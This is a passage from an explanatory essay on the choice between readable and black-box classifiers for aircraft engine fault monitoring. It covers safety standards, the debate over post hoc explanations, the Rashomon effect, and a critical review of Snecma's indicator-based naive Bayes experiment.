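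A naive Bayes classifier could fall into class I, because its calculation is a short multiplication, or into class II, because its probabilities come from data. No physical law predicts those probabilities, and current standards have no method for deciding whether the data were good enough. The case for class I would be even weaker if the program kept learning in service, since ISO/IEC warns that continuous learning moves a system away from its tested behaviour.

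The revision of IEC 61508 now uses these classes. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft scope of the third edition for comment. The scope includes class I software, and class II software if developers meet the extra requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It omits class III software, though engineers may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. BSI's draft of the software part is less clear because it names classes II and III without conditions.

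The vote on the final text of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) describes the change to the general part as a clarification of scope, with the details left to outside guidance. IEC's list of significant changes to the software part does not mention AI. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

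TS 22440 has three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part contains requirements and covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The third part contains worked examples, which an assessor with an unfamiliar model would want most. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of that part only in April 2026.

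Engineers can use a simpler system to guard against unsafe actions by an opaque model. IEC 61508 recommends a "safety bag" at SIL 2 and above, which is a second, independent computer, built to a different specification, that prevents the main one from doing anything unsafe. It doesn't need to check whether the main computer's outputs are correct. Suppose a neural network adjusts a reactor for efficiency and a separate circuit cuts the heating above a fixed temperature. The network can then be completely opaque, provided the circuit is reliable enough to meet the required SIL on its own.

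Using a second system to catch a model's mistakes works less well for a monitoring classifier, whose most dangerous mistake is missing a fault. The second system can only catch that mistake if it can detect the fault by itself.

### European aviation

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines three levels of AI based on the human's role. At Level 1, the system assists a person by presenting information better (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system can carry out some decisions under human direction or supervision. At Level 3, the system acts largely by itself. A classifier that proposes a diagnosis to an engine operator would most naturally belong to Level 1B.

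This guidance has mostly consisted of concept papers, which tell companies what EASA expects to ask for but do not bind them. EASA began moving towards formal rules in November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 and concentrates on systems that learn from data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add these general specifications to the rules for particular fields of aviation. In June 2026 it also proposed a third issue of the concept paper.

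EASA asks for explanations that are understandable, reliable and relevant, with detail and timing suited to the person receiving them, but it does not require the model itself to be interpretable. A pilot with seconds to act, a maintenance engineer with hours and an accident investigator need different explanations. Post hoc explanations can qualify, but the developer has to show that they are reliable. The naive Bayes table has an advantage here because the table is the model itself.

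Tools get lighter treatment when somebody fully and independently verifies their output. An engine monitor's output is only partly verified. An operator reviews every alert, and a mechanic may look inside a flagged engine with a borescope, but nobody independently inspects the thousands of engines that the classifier passed as healthy, which include any with faults it missed. A monitor that adds to an existing inspection schedule has a stronger case for lighter treatment than one that replaces inspections.

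### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban opaque models. For uses that it classes as high-risk, it sets requirements that the provider must meet before selling the system.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where applicable, information that helps people explain or interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the circumstances, they must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article also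 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

Neither article mentions interpretable models. A neural network with good instructions, honest accuracy figures and a useful explanation tool could comply, while a naive Bayes classifier might not if its indicators were so badly chosen that users couldn't make sense of them. The law covers both kinds of program. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed Bayesian estimation among the techniques it counted as AI, as Sovrano and Masetti report. The final text instead has a general definition based on systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and a classifier trained on past cases would ordinarily fit it.

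High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Its preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, so some monitoring software clearly qualifies.

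In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. The requirements for high-risk uses such as infrastructure now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws apply from August 2028. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a tool that only advises maintenance staff is less likely to count as one.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to airliners and their engines. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA's proposed specifications are a step towards this. An engine manufacturer will therefore deal with the Act mainly through its usual regulator.

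### The American test for clinical software

American medical law comes closest to rewarding a readable model. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, which exempts it from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or measuring equipment.
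2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe the program's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation in plain language. It also recommends that the software show which patient information it used and what is missing. Even clear software has trouble meeting the fourth condition when decisions are time-critical, because the professional may have no time for review.

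An opaque model is still legal under this scheme, but its developer has to go through the FDA. The condition applies to the basis of a recommendation, which need not be the whole calculation. A doctor who can see the guideline and laboratory results behind a suggestion may be able to judge it without tracing every step, just as an operator can judge an engine alert from a plot of turbine temperature.

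The FDA's test would not help much with the medical counterpart of an engine monitor. A program that watches a patient's heart signal for early signs of failure analyses a signal from measuring equipment, so it does not meet the first condition. American law gives no exemption for being readable to that kind of monitoring, even if a nurse can read every number in the program.

### Why Snecma's refusal is a custom

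When Rabenoro and colleagues wrote their papers in 2014 and 2015, the AI Act was nearly a decade away and EASA had not published any guidance on AI. IEC 61508 already had its row on automatic fault correction in safety systems, but the group's classifier only advised ground staff about maintenance. The American rule that requires some airlines to monitor their engines doesn't prescribe a type of model.

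The group based its choice on what its operators would accept, given their training. Rolls-Royce had chosen neural networks instead. The two engine makers could differ because the choice was theirs.

A custom of this kind is easier to change than a standard, and it can be more demanding. Neither the AI Act nor EASA's guidance would rule out a neural network with a good explanation tool, but Snecma's operators might still refuse to use one. No committee has to publish reasons for the custom or invite comments on it, so the case for it depends on whether operators do better with a model they can read.

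## The argument for refusing black boxes, and the replies

The Snecma group gave only brief reasons for refusing black boxes. Researchers in medicine and criminal justice have argued the matter at much greater length, and most of their case applies to an engine operator too. It has five premises:

1. The operator answers for the decision.
2. An operator who answers for a decision must be able to check the advice behind it.
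3. Checking the advice requires seeing the model's real reasons.
4. Post hoc explanations do not reliably give those reasons.
5. A readable model costs little accuracy.

The conclusion is that a company should refuse a black box for this kind of work and build a readable model instead. This depends heavily on the claim about accuracy. Without that claim, the argument shows only that a black box has a drawback, which a company would have to weigh against the extra faults the black box might catch.

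Hardly anyone disputes that the operator is responsible for the decision, since both Snecma and Rolls-Royce leave the final judgement to a person. It is also plausible that a responsible operator must be able to check the classifier's output. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that, in general, people can question and challenge a decision only if somebody can explain the reasons for it. An airline that loses a week's flying to a needless engine removal will want a better explanation than that the program flagged the engine.

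### Rudin's case

Rudin objects to the common practice of using a black box and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases. When it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users get a wrong account one time in ten and can't tell when.

Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs can get the reasons wrong. ProPublica, an American news organisation, built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict rearrest and whose workings are secret. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Similarly, when a damaged compressor raises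 both an engine's turbine temperature and its vibration, an explanation may give temperature as the reason although the classifier relied on vibration.

Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map shows which parts of an image most influenced a neural network, but not how. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

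People also often know something that isn't in the program's data. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and a judge who can't see the formula may not realise that it is missing. Similarly, an engine operator who hears that mechanics replaced a temperature sensor last week can't respond correctly to an alert without knowing whether it came from that sensor. Complicated inputs also lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more answers that COMPAS needs, nearly three forms in four will contain an error.

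Rudin then argues that readable models sacrifice little or no accuracy. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, inspection reports and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading their models to find mistakes in the data, then correcting those mistakes. Their most accurate models were small and used meaningful features.

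Rudin has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but accepts that one could exist. This experience comes from criminal justice, health care, power grids and credit, where the data are mostly tables of meaningful facts, so it is weaker evidence about raw images or sound.

Rudin proposes two possible rules for governments. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The EU AI Act contains neither. The milder rule would suit engine monitoring, since manufacturers would have to quantify the accuracy they gain or lose by using a black box.

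### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Their neural network was more accurate than logistic regression. In a class presentation on the case, Verma and Gill report an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. This measure is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

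The researchers also had a method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying, which is the opposite of what doctors believe. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains how the rule came about:

1. Doctors consider asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk.
2. Hospitals therefore treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner.
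3. This care works so well that asthmatics die less often than other pneumonia patients.
4. The rule-learning program found the lower death rate in the data and turned it into a rule.

A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the very patients who most needed a bed.

The neural network was trained on the same data, so it had probably learned the same pattern, although nobody could inspect it to find out. The researchers might have been able to correct it for asthma, but they worried more about other bad patterns that the rules hadn't revealed, so they used logistic regression instead. Logistic regression can learn the asthma pattern too, but its developers can find the weight for asthma and change it.

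They were right to worry. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that a modern readable model later showed the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease, both of which the rules from the 1990s had missed.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Other patients from the same hospitals would have received the same care, so the asthmatics among them would also have died less often, and the network's predictions would have been correct. The error appears only when a hospital uses the predictions to decide who gets that care. Reading the model isn't enough on its own either. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, warns that even a readable model shows correlations, not causes. It took medical knowledge to recognise the asthma rule as dangerous.

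An engine classifier could go wrong in the same way. If mechanics have always inspected engines promptly after a sudden rise in vibration, few of those engines will have gone on to fail, and a classifier trained on failures could treat the rise as a good sign. An engineer who read the model would spot this at once. Catching such errors is probably the best reason for an engine maker to want a readable model. One expert could catch them before anyone used the model, so this benefit doesn't depend on operators checking every alert.

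A company could instead train a readable model as an audit and then use the black box anyway. The rules of the 1990s amounted to such an audit, and they revealed one of the three problems researchers now know about.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some critics deny that the person in charge needs to check the reasoning at all. The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters most. As *“Just” accuracy?* summarises the position, doctors can't always explain how a treatment works, and neither their practice nor their patients' rights depend on being able to. The usual example is lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades to stabilise mood, although nobody is sure why it works.

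A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it didn't. On this view, a classifier with excellent test results is better than one with mediocre results, even if only the second offers plausible reasons for its outputs.

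Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion because they distrust post hoc explanations. They would rather have developers validate a medical program thoroughly than attach an explanation to it. They therefore accept one premise of the case against black boxes, that post hoc explanations are unreliable, but reject its conclusion.

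Some of the replies work only in medicine, because they depend on duties to patients that operators don't have to an engine. *“Just” accuracy?* answers London on grounds of fairness, since hospitals that ration treatment owe patients an account of how they chose. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain a decision give their patients less respectful care.

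Chan also argues that doctors may use a black box as a "co-pilot", much like a spellchecker, if they can confirm its accuracy independently. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, likewise finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By this distinction, an engine classifier that only advises an operator is easier to defend than one that acts on its own.

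Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability partly because doctors may prefer a system they can interpret, and a more accurate one does no good if they won't use it. This is close to Snecma's reason, although a company could try to train its operators to accept a system they can't interpret.

The most serious problem with relying on test results for engines is that there are few faults to test on, whereas people can trust a drug after trials on many patients. To be 95% confident that a classifier catches at least 99% of faults, a company would have to test it on about 300 real faults without a miss. Thirty faults without a miss would show only that the detection rate is above about 90%. At the CFM56-7B's shutdown rate, 300 shutdowns would take 150 million hours of flying, and records of early faults are scarce too.

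False alarms are much easier to measure than missed faults, because there are plenty of healthy engines. A manufacturer can measure any classifier's false-alarm rate quite precisely, whether or not anyone can read the model. London's standard is therefore realistic for false alarms but very hard to meet for missed faults. An expert who reads the model can partly make up for this, for instance by noticing that none of its indicators would respond to a leaking oil seal.

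### Instruments and colleagues

Operators already rely on things they can't explain. Few could describe how the electronics in a vibration sensor turn movement into a number, and they can't observe a colleague's reasoning. If checking a reading or a judgment always required seeing how it was actually produced, operators couldn't check their sensors or their colleagues.

A black-box classifier differs from both sensors and colleagues, however. Technicians can test a vibration sensor against a known vibration, and because it measures only one thing, a wrong reading often conflicts with the other sensors. They can check a classifier's verdict of "faulty" only against the engine itself. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* grants that the human brain is a black box but points out that one can question a person about a decision. The answers may be rationalisations, but a colleague who can't say which reading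 caused concern has at least shown that the judgement is weak.

The premise that an operator must know a classifier's real reasons to check its conclusion is too strong, because there may be another way to find out whether the conclusion is true. A borescope will show a damaged compressor blade whatever the classifier relied on. But inspections take time, somebody has to decide where to look, and most alerts are false, so reasons are useful mainly for sorting alerts before anyone inspects an engine.

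Seeing the reasons doesn't guarantee a good check either. *No silver bullet* shows that an explanation read straight off an interpretable model can be correct and still contain irrelevant conditions. Take a tiny decision tree that first checks whether vibration has risen and raises an alert if it has. If not, it raises an alert if turbine temperature has jumped. For an engine with steady vibration and a temperature jump, the path reads "vibration steady, temperature jumped, alert". An operator could easily conclude that the steady vibration mattered, but the temperature jump would have led to an alert whether or not vibration had risen. A program can quickly remove such conditions from the explanations of decision trees and lists of rules, so some computation can help even with a readable model.

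### What post hoc explanations can do

Engineers have particular reasons to distrust post hoc explanations. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, find that these methods struggle with strongly correlated inputs and with systems that change over time. Both problems arise in engines, because many readings rise and fall together and faults develop over many flights.

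Still, an explanation that is sometimes wrong can be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand roughly how a black box behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. Whether operators benefit has to be tested in experiments, which a later section covers.

Rudin's proof that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations meant to imitate the whole model. A statement about only some of the model's predictions can be exactly true. An example is "whenever turbine temperature has jumped and compressor efficiency has dropped, this forest votes for a fault." A program can prove this statement if the forest isn't too large.

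An operator can also treat an explanation as a hint about where to look. If it names turbine temperature but the temperature plot is flat, the operator knows that something is wrong with the alert or the explanation. This method fails when the explanation points to a real change that had nothing to do with the alert, because the operator finds apparent confirmation and stops looking. Rudin suggests calling these outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which might make operators more careful with them.

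### What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers who build readable models disagree about whether readability reduces accuracy. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that there is often a trade-off between the two. They say random forests, neural networks and boosted trees (sequences of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones) are usually more accurate than logistic regression, naive Bayes and single decision trees, often significantly so. Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features.

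The pneumonia data fit both views. In the 1990s, logistic regression performed much worse than the neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes newer readable models that appear to match neural networks on medical problems. These additive models fit a separate curve for each feature's effect and add up the results. Much of the earlier gap was evidently due to the particular readable model the researchers had.

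There is also a theoretical reason to expect good readable models. Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into mathematics. Write L(f) for the error of a model f on the training data, f* for the model with the lowest error, and θ for a tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

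L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of at most 15%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, and the simple ones are in effect a random sample of them. The table shows how many simple models are enough to give at least a 99% chance that one of them is nearly as good as the best model of any kind.

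| Share of all models that are nearly as good as the best | Simple models that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 0.5% | 1,051 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 2% | 262 |
| 5% | 104 |

The more good models there are, the more likely it is that a simple one is among them. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that simple models are scattered randomly, which Semenova and colleagues call artificial. Simple models could all lie in a region with no good ones. The researchers also prove a version without this assumption, but it requires every good complicated model to have a simple one close to it, which is hard to verify in practice.

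They therefore looked at 38 public tabular data sets, most with 15 to 25 features. For each one they estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees up to seven questions deep, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They then ran five standard algorithms, including logistic regression, single trees, random forests and boosted trees. Wherever the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed within about 5 points of one another. Even a large ratio meant that only about one tree in 10^39 was good. Where the ratio was small, the algorithms sometimes performed about equally and sometimes very differently.

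A developer can therefore start with a quick test by running several standard algorithms. If they all do about equally well, searching for an accurate readable model is probably worth the effort.

For rare faults, though, a tolerance of 5 points is far too generous. The Rashomon set would include even a program that calls every engine healthy, as well as a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten times the best detector's 0.1%. Engine makers should compare models by how many faults they catch at the same false-alarm rate.

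Direct comparisons on small tables also show little difference in accuracy. In *Probability Series Expansion Classifier that is Interpretable by Design*, Agarwal and Hudson (2017) built a classifier that averages probabilities counted from the training data, and tested it against random forests on four data sets. Both methods scored 96.8% on the voting records of members of Congress and 85.0% on heart scans. On bacterial DNA, the new classifier scored 95.3% and random forests 94.3%, a difference of one sequence out of 106. On lymph images that doctors had already described in words, the new classifier scored 86.4% and random forests 87.2%.

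It is less clear whether people can read this classifier. It uses combinations of up to four features, and when Agarwal and Hudson explained one wrong prediction, the six most important combinations made up only 36% of the total weight. An operator would have to read many more to see most of the evidence.

More recently, Zapata Gonzalez again concluded that readable models can compete with black boxes on data in tables. The strongest new competitors are neural networks such as TabPFN, which are pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables and can classify the rows of a new, small table without further training. The tests by Semenova and colleagues and by Agarwal and Hudson predate these networks, so they don't show how much worse a readable model would perform. That comparison matters for engine makers because their tables of known faults are small.

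The gap is usually wider for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* likewise warns that many real problems are beyond models that people can read directly. Some researchers have narrowed the gap for images. Rudin describes neural networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training images. They are about as accurate as the ordinary networks the researchers started from. The user can see which parts matched, but the similarity score still comes from layers that nobody can read.

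Engine data can be a table, such as a snapshot of temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds, or something more like sound, such as a raw vibration recording. Snecma's experts turned signals into yes-or-no indicators, which gave the classifier a table to work with. The experts therefore do part of the work of making the classifier readable, because they have to design the indicators. The next section covers the accuracy they achieved.

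An opaque model may still predict better after all this work. *Stop comparing spells* gives a hypothetical case where a readable model predicts 75% of cardiac arrests in intensive care and an opaque one predicts 85%. It first replies that such gaps often mean nobody has invested enough in the readable model. That suspicion is fair, but it doesn't help a hospital or an engine maker that has already tried to improve its readable model.

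Suppose the same two detection rates applied to 100,000 engines, 100 of them faulty. The opaque model would catch ten more faults. If it also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, operators would dismiss about 100 more false alerts, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. Most airlines would gladly spend that time to catch ten more faults, and a company that refused the opaque model would struggle to defend its decision. But the company would first need to know that the ten-point gap was real. With only 20 real faults to test on, the two models would catch 15 and 17, and that difference could easily be luck.

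## Building a classifier from indicators that experts understand

The Snecma group's method turns what engine experts know into hundreds of yes-or-no indicators, selects the most useful ones, and gives them to a classifier. Rabenoro and colleagues designed it this way because an expert can usually describe the change that would be an early sign of a fault, such as a jump in the corrected turbine temperature, but can rarely specify how many flights to compare or how big a difference should count. So the experts choose the tests, and a program works out the settings from examples.

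### From a hint to an indicator

For example, to look for a jump in the residuals of one reading over 150 flights, the program takes a window of 30 consecutive flights, splits it into two halves of 15 and tests whether the halves differ. It then moves the window forward one flight and repeats the test until it has tried all 121 positions. A jump shows up most clearly when the window is centred on it.

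The group used three standard statistical tests:

- The Mann-Whitney U test compares the ranks of the values. If nearly all the values in one half are higher than those in the other, the average has probably moved.
- The F-test compares how widely the two halves scatter. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for any difference between the two distributions.

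Each test produces a p-value, which is low when the difference would be unlikely in a healthy signal. The test is positive if the p-value falls below the significance level. Because the experts could give only rough guidance on the settings, the group ran every test with windows of 30, 50 and 100 readings and at levels of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.5. The simplest indicator is "yes" if the test is positive in at least one window.

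That rule is far too easy to satisfy. On a healthy signal of 150 readings, a test at the 0.1 level will be positive in about 12 of the 121 windows by chance. The group therefore added confirmation rules, similar to the six-days-out-of-seven rule for oil consumption. One rule requires a certain share of all windows to be positive (10%, 30% or 50%). Another requires an unbroken run of positive windows making up one of those shares. The last requires 2 of 3, 3 of 5 or 4 of 5 consecutive windows to be positive.

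These rules provide less confirmation than they seem to because the windows overlap. Two 30-reading windows that start one reading apart share 29 readings, so the second positive result adds little to the first. The group also tried starting them 5 or 10 readings apart, but windows that start 10 apart still share 20.

The indicators add up as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
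| Simple indicators | 3 tests × 3 window lengths × 3 levels | 27 |
| Confirmation indicators | 27 × 3 rules × 3 settings × 3 spacings | 729 |
| Both kinds | 27 + 729 | 756 |
| Same again on a smoothed signal | 756 × 2 | 1,512 |
| Distinct indicators | Duplicates removed | 810 |

The experts recommended smoothing the signal by replacing each reading with an average over five readings. Smoothing often did not change the test results, and at the 0.5 level nearly every window was positive regardless of the rule. Almost half of the 1,512 indicators therefore produced the same results as another indicator on all 6,000 signals in the experiment.

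*Anomaly Detection Based on Aggregation of Indicators* (Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014) tested a random forest on signals with more extreme outliers. Adding the confirmation indicators raised the share of signals classified correctly from 73.2% to 76.6%. The group wanted the confirmation rules mainly to limit false alarms, but it reported only overall accuracy for this test.

### Why the indicators are yes or no

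The program could have passed the p-values directly to the classifier, but the group feared that operators would misread them. An operator could easily read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the engine is healthy, when it means that a healthy engine would produce a difference at least this large 3% of the time. Because faults are so rare, the engine may still be almost certainly healthy. The scale also runs backwards, with lower values more alarming.

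Yes-or-no indicators also have practical advantages. Signals of different lengths yield different numbers of p-values but always the same list of indicators. Indicators from the oil system and the compressor can go into one classifier without converting units.

Reducing each test to a yes-or-no indicator loses information. An indicator at the 0.005 level is "yes" whether the p-value is 0.004 or one in a billion. Running each test at three levels restores some detail if the selection step keeps more than one level. The group considered the loss minor provided the indicators covered every way an engine can fail, but acknowledged that this would need checking against experience in service.

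### Choosing a short list

To reduce 810 indicators, many of them nearly identical, to a list that an operator could read, the group chose mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance), a selection method that Peng, Long and Ding published in 2005.

It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities x and y,

I(x; y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

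where the sum covers every combination of their values. The result is zero if x and y are unrelated. The method builds its list one indicator at a time. If S is the set of indicators already on the list and c is the class, it adds the indicator f with the highest value of

I(f; c) − (1/|S|) × Σ I(f; s), summed over every s in S

The first term is the relevance of f to the class. The second is its average redundancy with the indicators already chosen.

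Suppose half the signals are healthy, a quarter have a jump in the average and a quarter have wider scatter. The list already contains a U test that is positive for every jump and nothing else. The two candidates for the next place are a U test with a slightly longer window, which gives the same results as the first, and an F-test that is positive for 80% of the signals with wider scatter and nothing else.

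| Candidate | Relevance | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second U test | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| F-test | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The F-test wins, although it is the less informative of the two on its own.

The method penalizes repeats less as the list grows, because it averages the redundancy across the list. If an indicator copies one of 20 unrelated indicators, the penalty is only a twentieth of the overlap. Of the 23 indicators that the group eventually kept for its easier data set, 14 are versions of the U test, seven of the F-test and two of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

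The order of the list was also questionable. The 23rd indicator sharply reduced the errors on two classes, because it was positive for two-thirds of trends and almost no jumps. A better method would have ranked it much higher. Rabenoro and colleagues noticed this and suspected that mRMR was not giving the best order.

### The experiment

The group simulated its faults partly to find out whether collecting and labelling real ones would be worth the cost. Each of its two data sets has 6,000 signals, of which 3,000 are healthy. A healthy signal is pure random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and has between 100 and 200 readings. The 3,000 faulty signals start the same way and change somewhere in the middle 60% of their length:

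- In 1,000 signals, the average jumps by 1 to 5 standard deviations.
- In 1,000 signals, the standard deviation grows to between 1 and 5.
- In 1,000 signals, the average starts to climb steadily, by 0.02 to 3 standard deviations per reading.

This is set A. Set B is the same except that its jumps are half as large. The group deliberately left out any trend test, presumably to see how the method handles a fault the experts didn't foresee. A U test still reacts to a trend, because later readings are higher than earlier ones, but it reacts the same way to a jump.

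The group used about 1,000 signals from each set for training and the other 5,000 or so for testing. It tried lists of increasing length, up to 30 indicators, and kept the one with the best training accuracy.

| Classifier | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all 810 indicators | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| Naive Bayes, all 810 indicators | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| Naive Bayes after selection | 89.1% (23 indicators) | 88.1% (11 indicators) |

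Naive Bayes did badly on the full list because it counts near-duplicate indicators as independent evidence. Shortening the list removed most of that problem. The readable classifier still trails the forest by about four percentage points, which on set A means about two-thirds more mistakes.

To show which mistakes the classifier makes, the group printed a confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier assigned each true class to each possible class. It covers set A and naive Bayes with all 810 indicators:

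| True class | Called healthy | Called wider scatter | Called jump | Called trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,759 | 667 | 45 | 29 | 2,500 |
| Wider scatter | 64 | 712 | 50 | 3 | 829 |
| Jump | 7 | 2 | 783 | 37 | 829 |
| Trend | 32 | 7 | 195 | 595 | 829 |

The classifier raised a false alarm on 741 of 2,500 healthy signals (30%) and missed 103 of 2,487 faulty ones (4%). Of its 1,138 errors, 667 (59%) were healthy signals classified as wider scatter, although Rabenoro and colleagues write that the errors are not concentrated on one class. The other large group, 195 trends classified as jumps, matters much less because the operator still gets an alert and can see the trend on a plot.

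### How much the accuracy figures prove

The group published no confusion matrix for the 23-indicator classifier, the one it recommends. It plotted the error for each class against the length of the list, but the only number it gave for this classifier is the overall accuracy, 89.1%. From that number alone, the false-alarm rate, which matters most to an operator whose engines are nearly all healthy, could be anywhere between zero and 22%, depending on how the errors divide between healthy and faulty signals.

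The accuracy figures for naive Bayes also changed between papers. In the version for a Belgian-Dutch conference in June 2014, Rabenoro and colleagues reported 86.9% and 86.3% for naive Bayes on all 810 indicators, but their later papers give 77.2% and 73.8%. The forest's results are identical in both versions, so the data were probably the same. The group gave no reason for the change. In the June paper, naive Bayes wrongly flagged only 9% of healthy signals in set A, and cutting the list to nine indicators slightly lowered its accuracy, to 84.5%. The claim that selecting indicators greatly improves naive Bayes therefore depends on the later figures.

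A smaller doubt is how well the group separated training from testing. The probabilities it printed for the 23 indicators are exact fractions of 3,000 healthy signals and 1,000 signals of each fault, so the group evidently counted them on the whole data set, including the test signals. If the classifier used the same probabilities, the test signals had influenced its training. This probably made little difference, because one probability per indicator and class is easy to estimate. Choosing a few indicators out of many can also cause bias. In its simulations, *A Method for Avoiding Bias from Feature Selection* found substantial bias in naive Bayes models with yes-or-no features when training did not account for how the features had been selected.

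The equal mix of healthy and faulty signals is a more serious problem, and it affects the selection of indicators as well as the final score. Mutual information depends on how common each class is. For example, one indicator might catch 97% of faults and be positive for 4% of healthy engines, while another catches 70% and is positive for only 0.1%. When half the engines are faulty, the first carries more information about the class (0.78 bits against 0.49). When one engine in 1,000 is faulty, the second carries more (0.0058 bits against 0.0043), and 41% of its alerts are real faults, against 2% for the first. A selection method trained on balanced data will tend to choose the wrong one. Developers can adjust the base rate in naive Bayes afterwards, but that won't restore an indicator they have already discarded.

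Rabenoro and colleagues concede that accuracy is not the best measure for rare faults, and add that a missed fault and a needless inspection have very different costs. They still used accuracy to choose the length of the list and compare the classifiers.

Many of the simulated faults are also unrealistically obvious. A trend in the middle of the simulated range rises by 1.5 standard deviations per reading, or 15 standard deviations in ten readings, which anyone could spot without a classifier. Each simulated signal is a single series of readings, although the group had set out to help operators combine possibly conflicting evidence from different subsystems. It listed data with several readings per engine as future work.

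The group wrote that each indicator is "supposedly easy to interpret by operators", and "supposedly" is fair because no operator took part in the experiment.

### Noisier data

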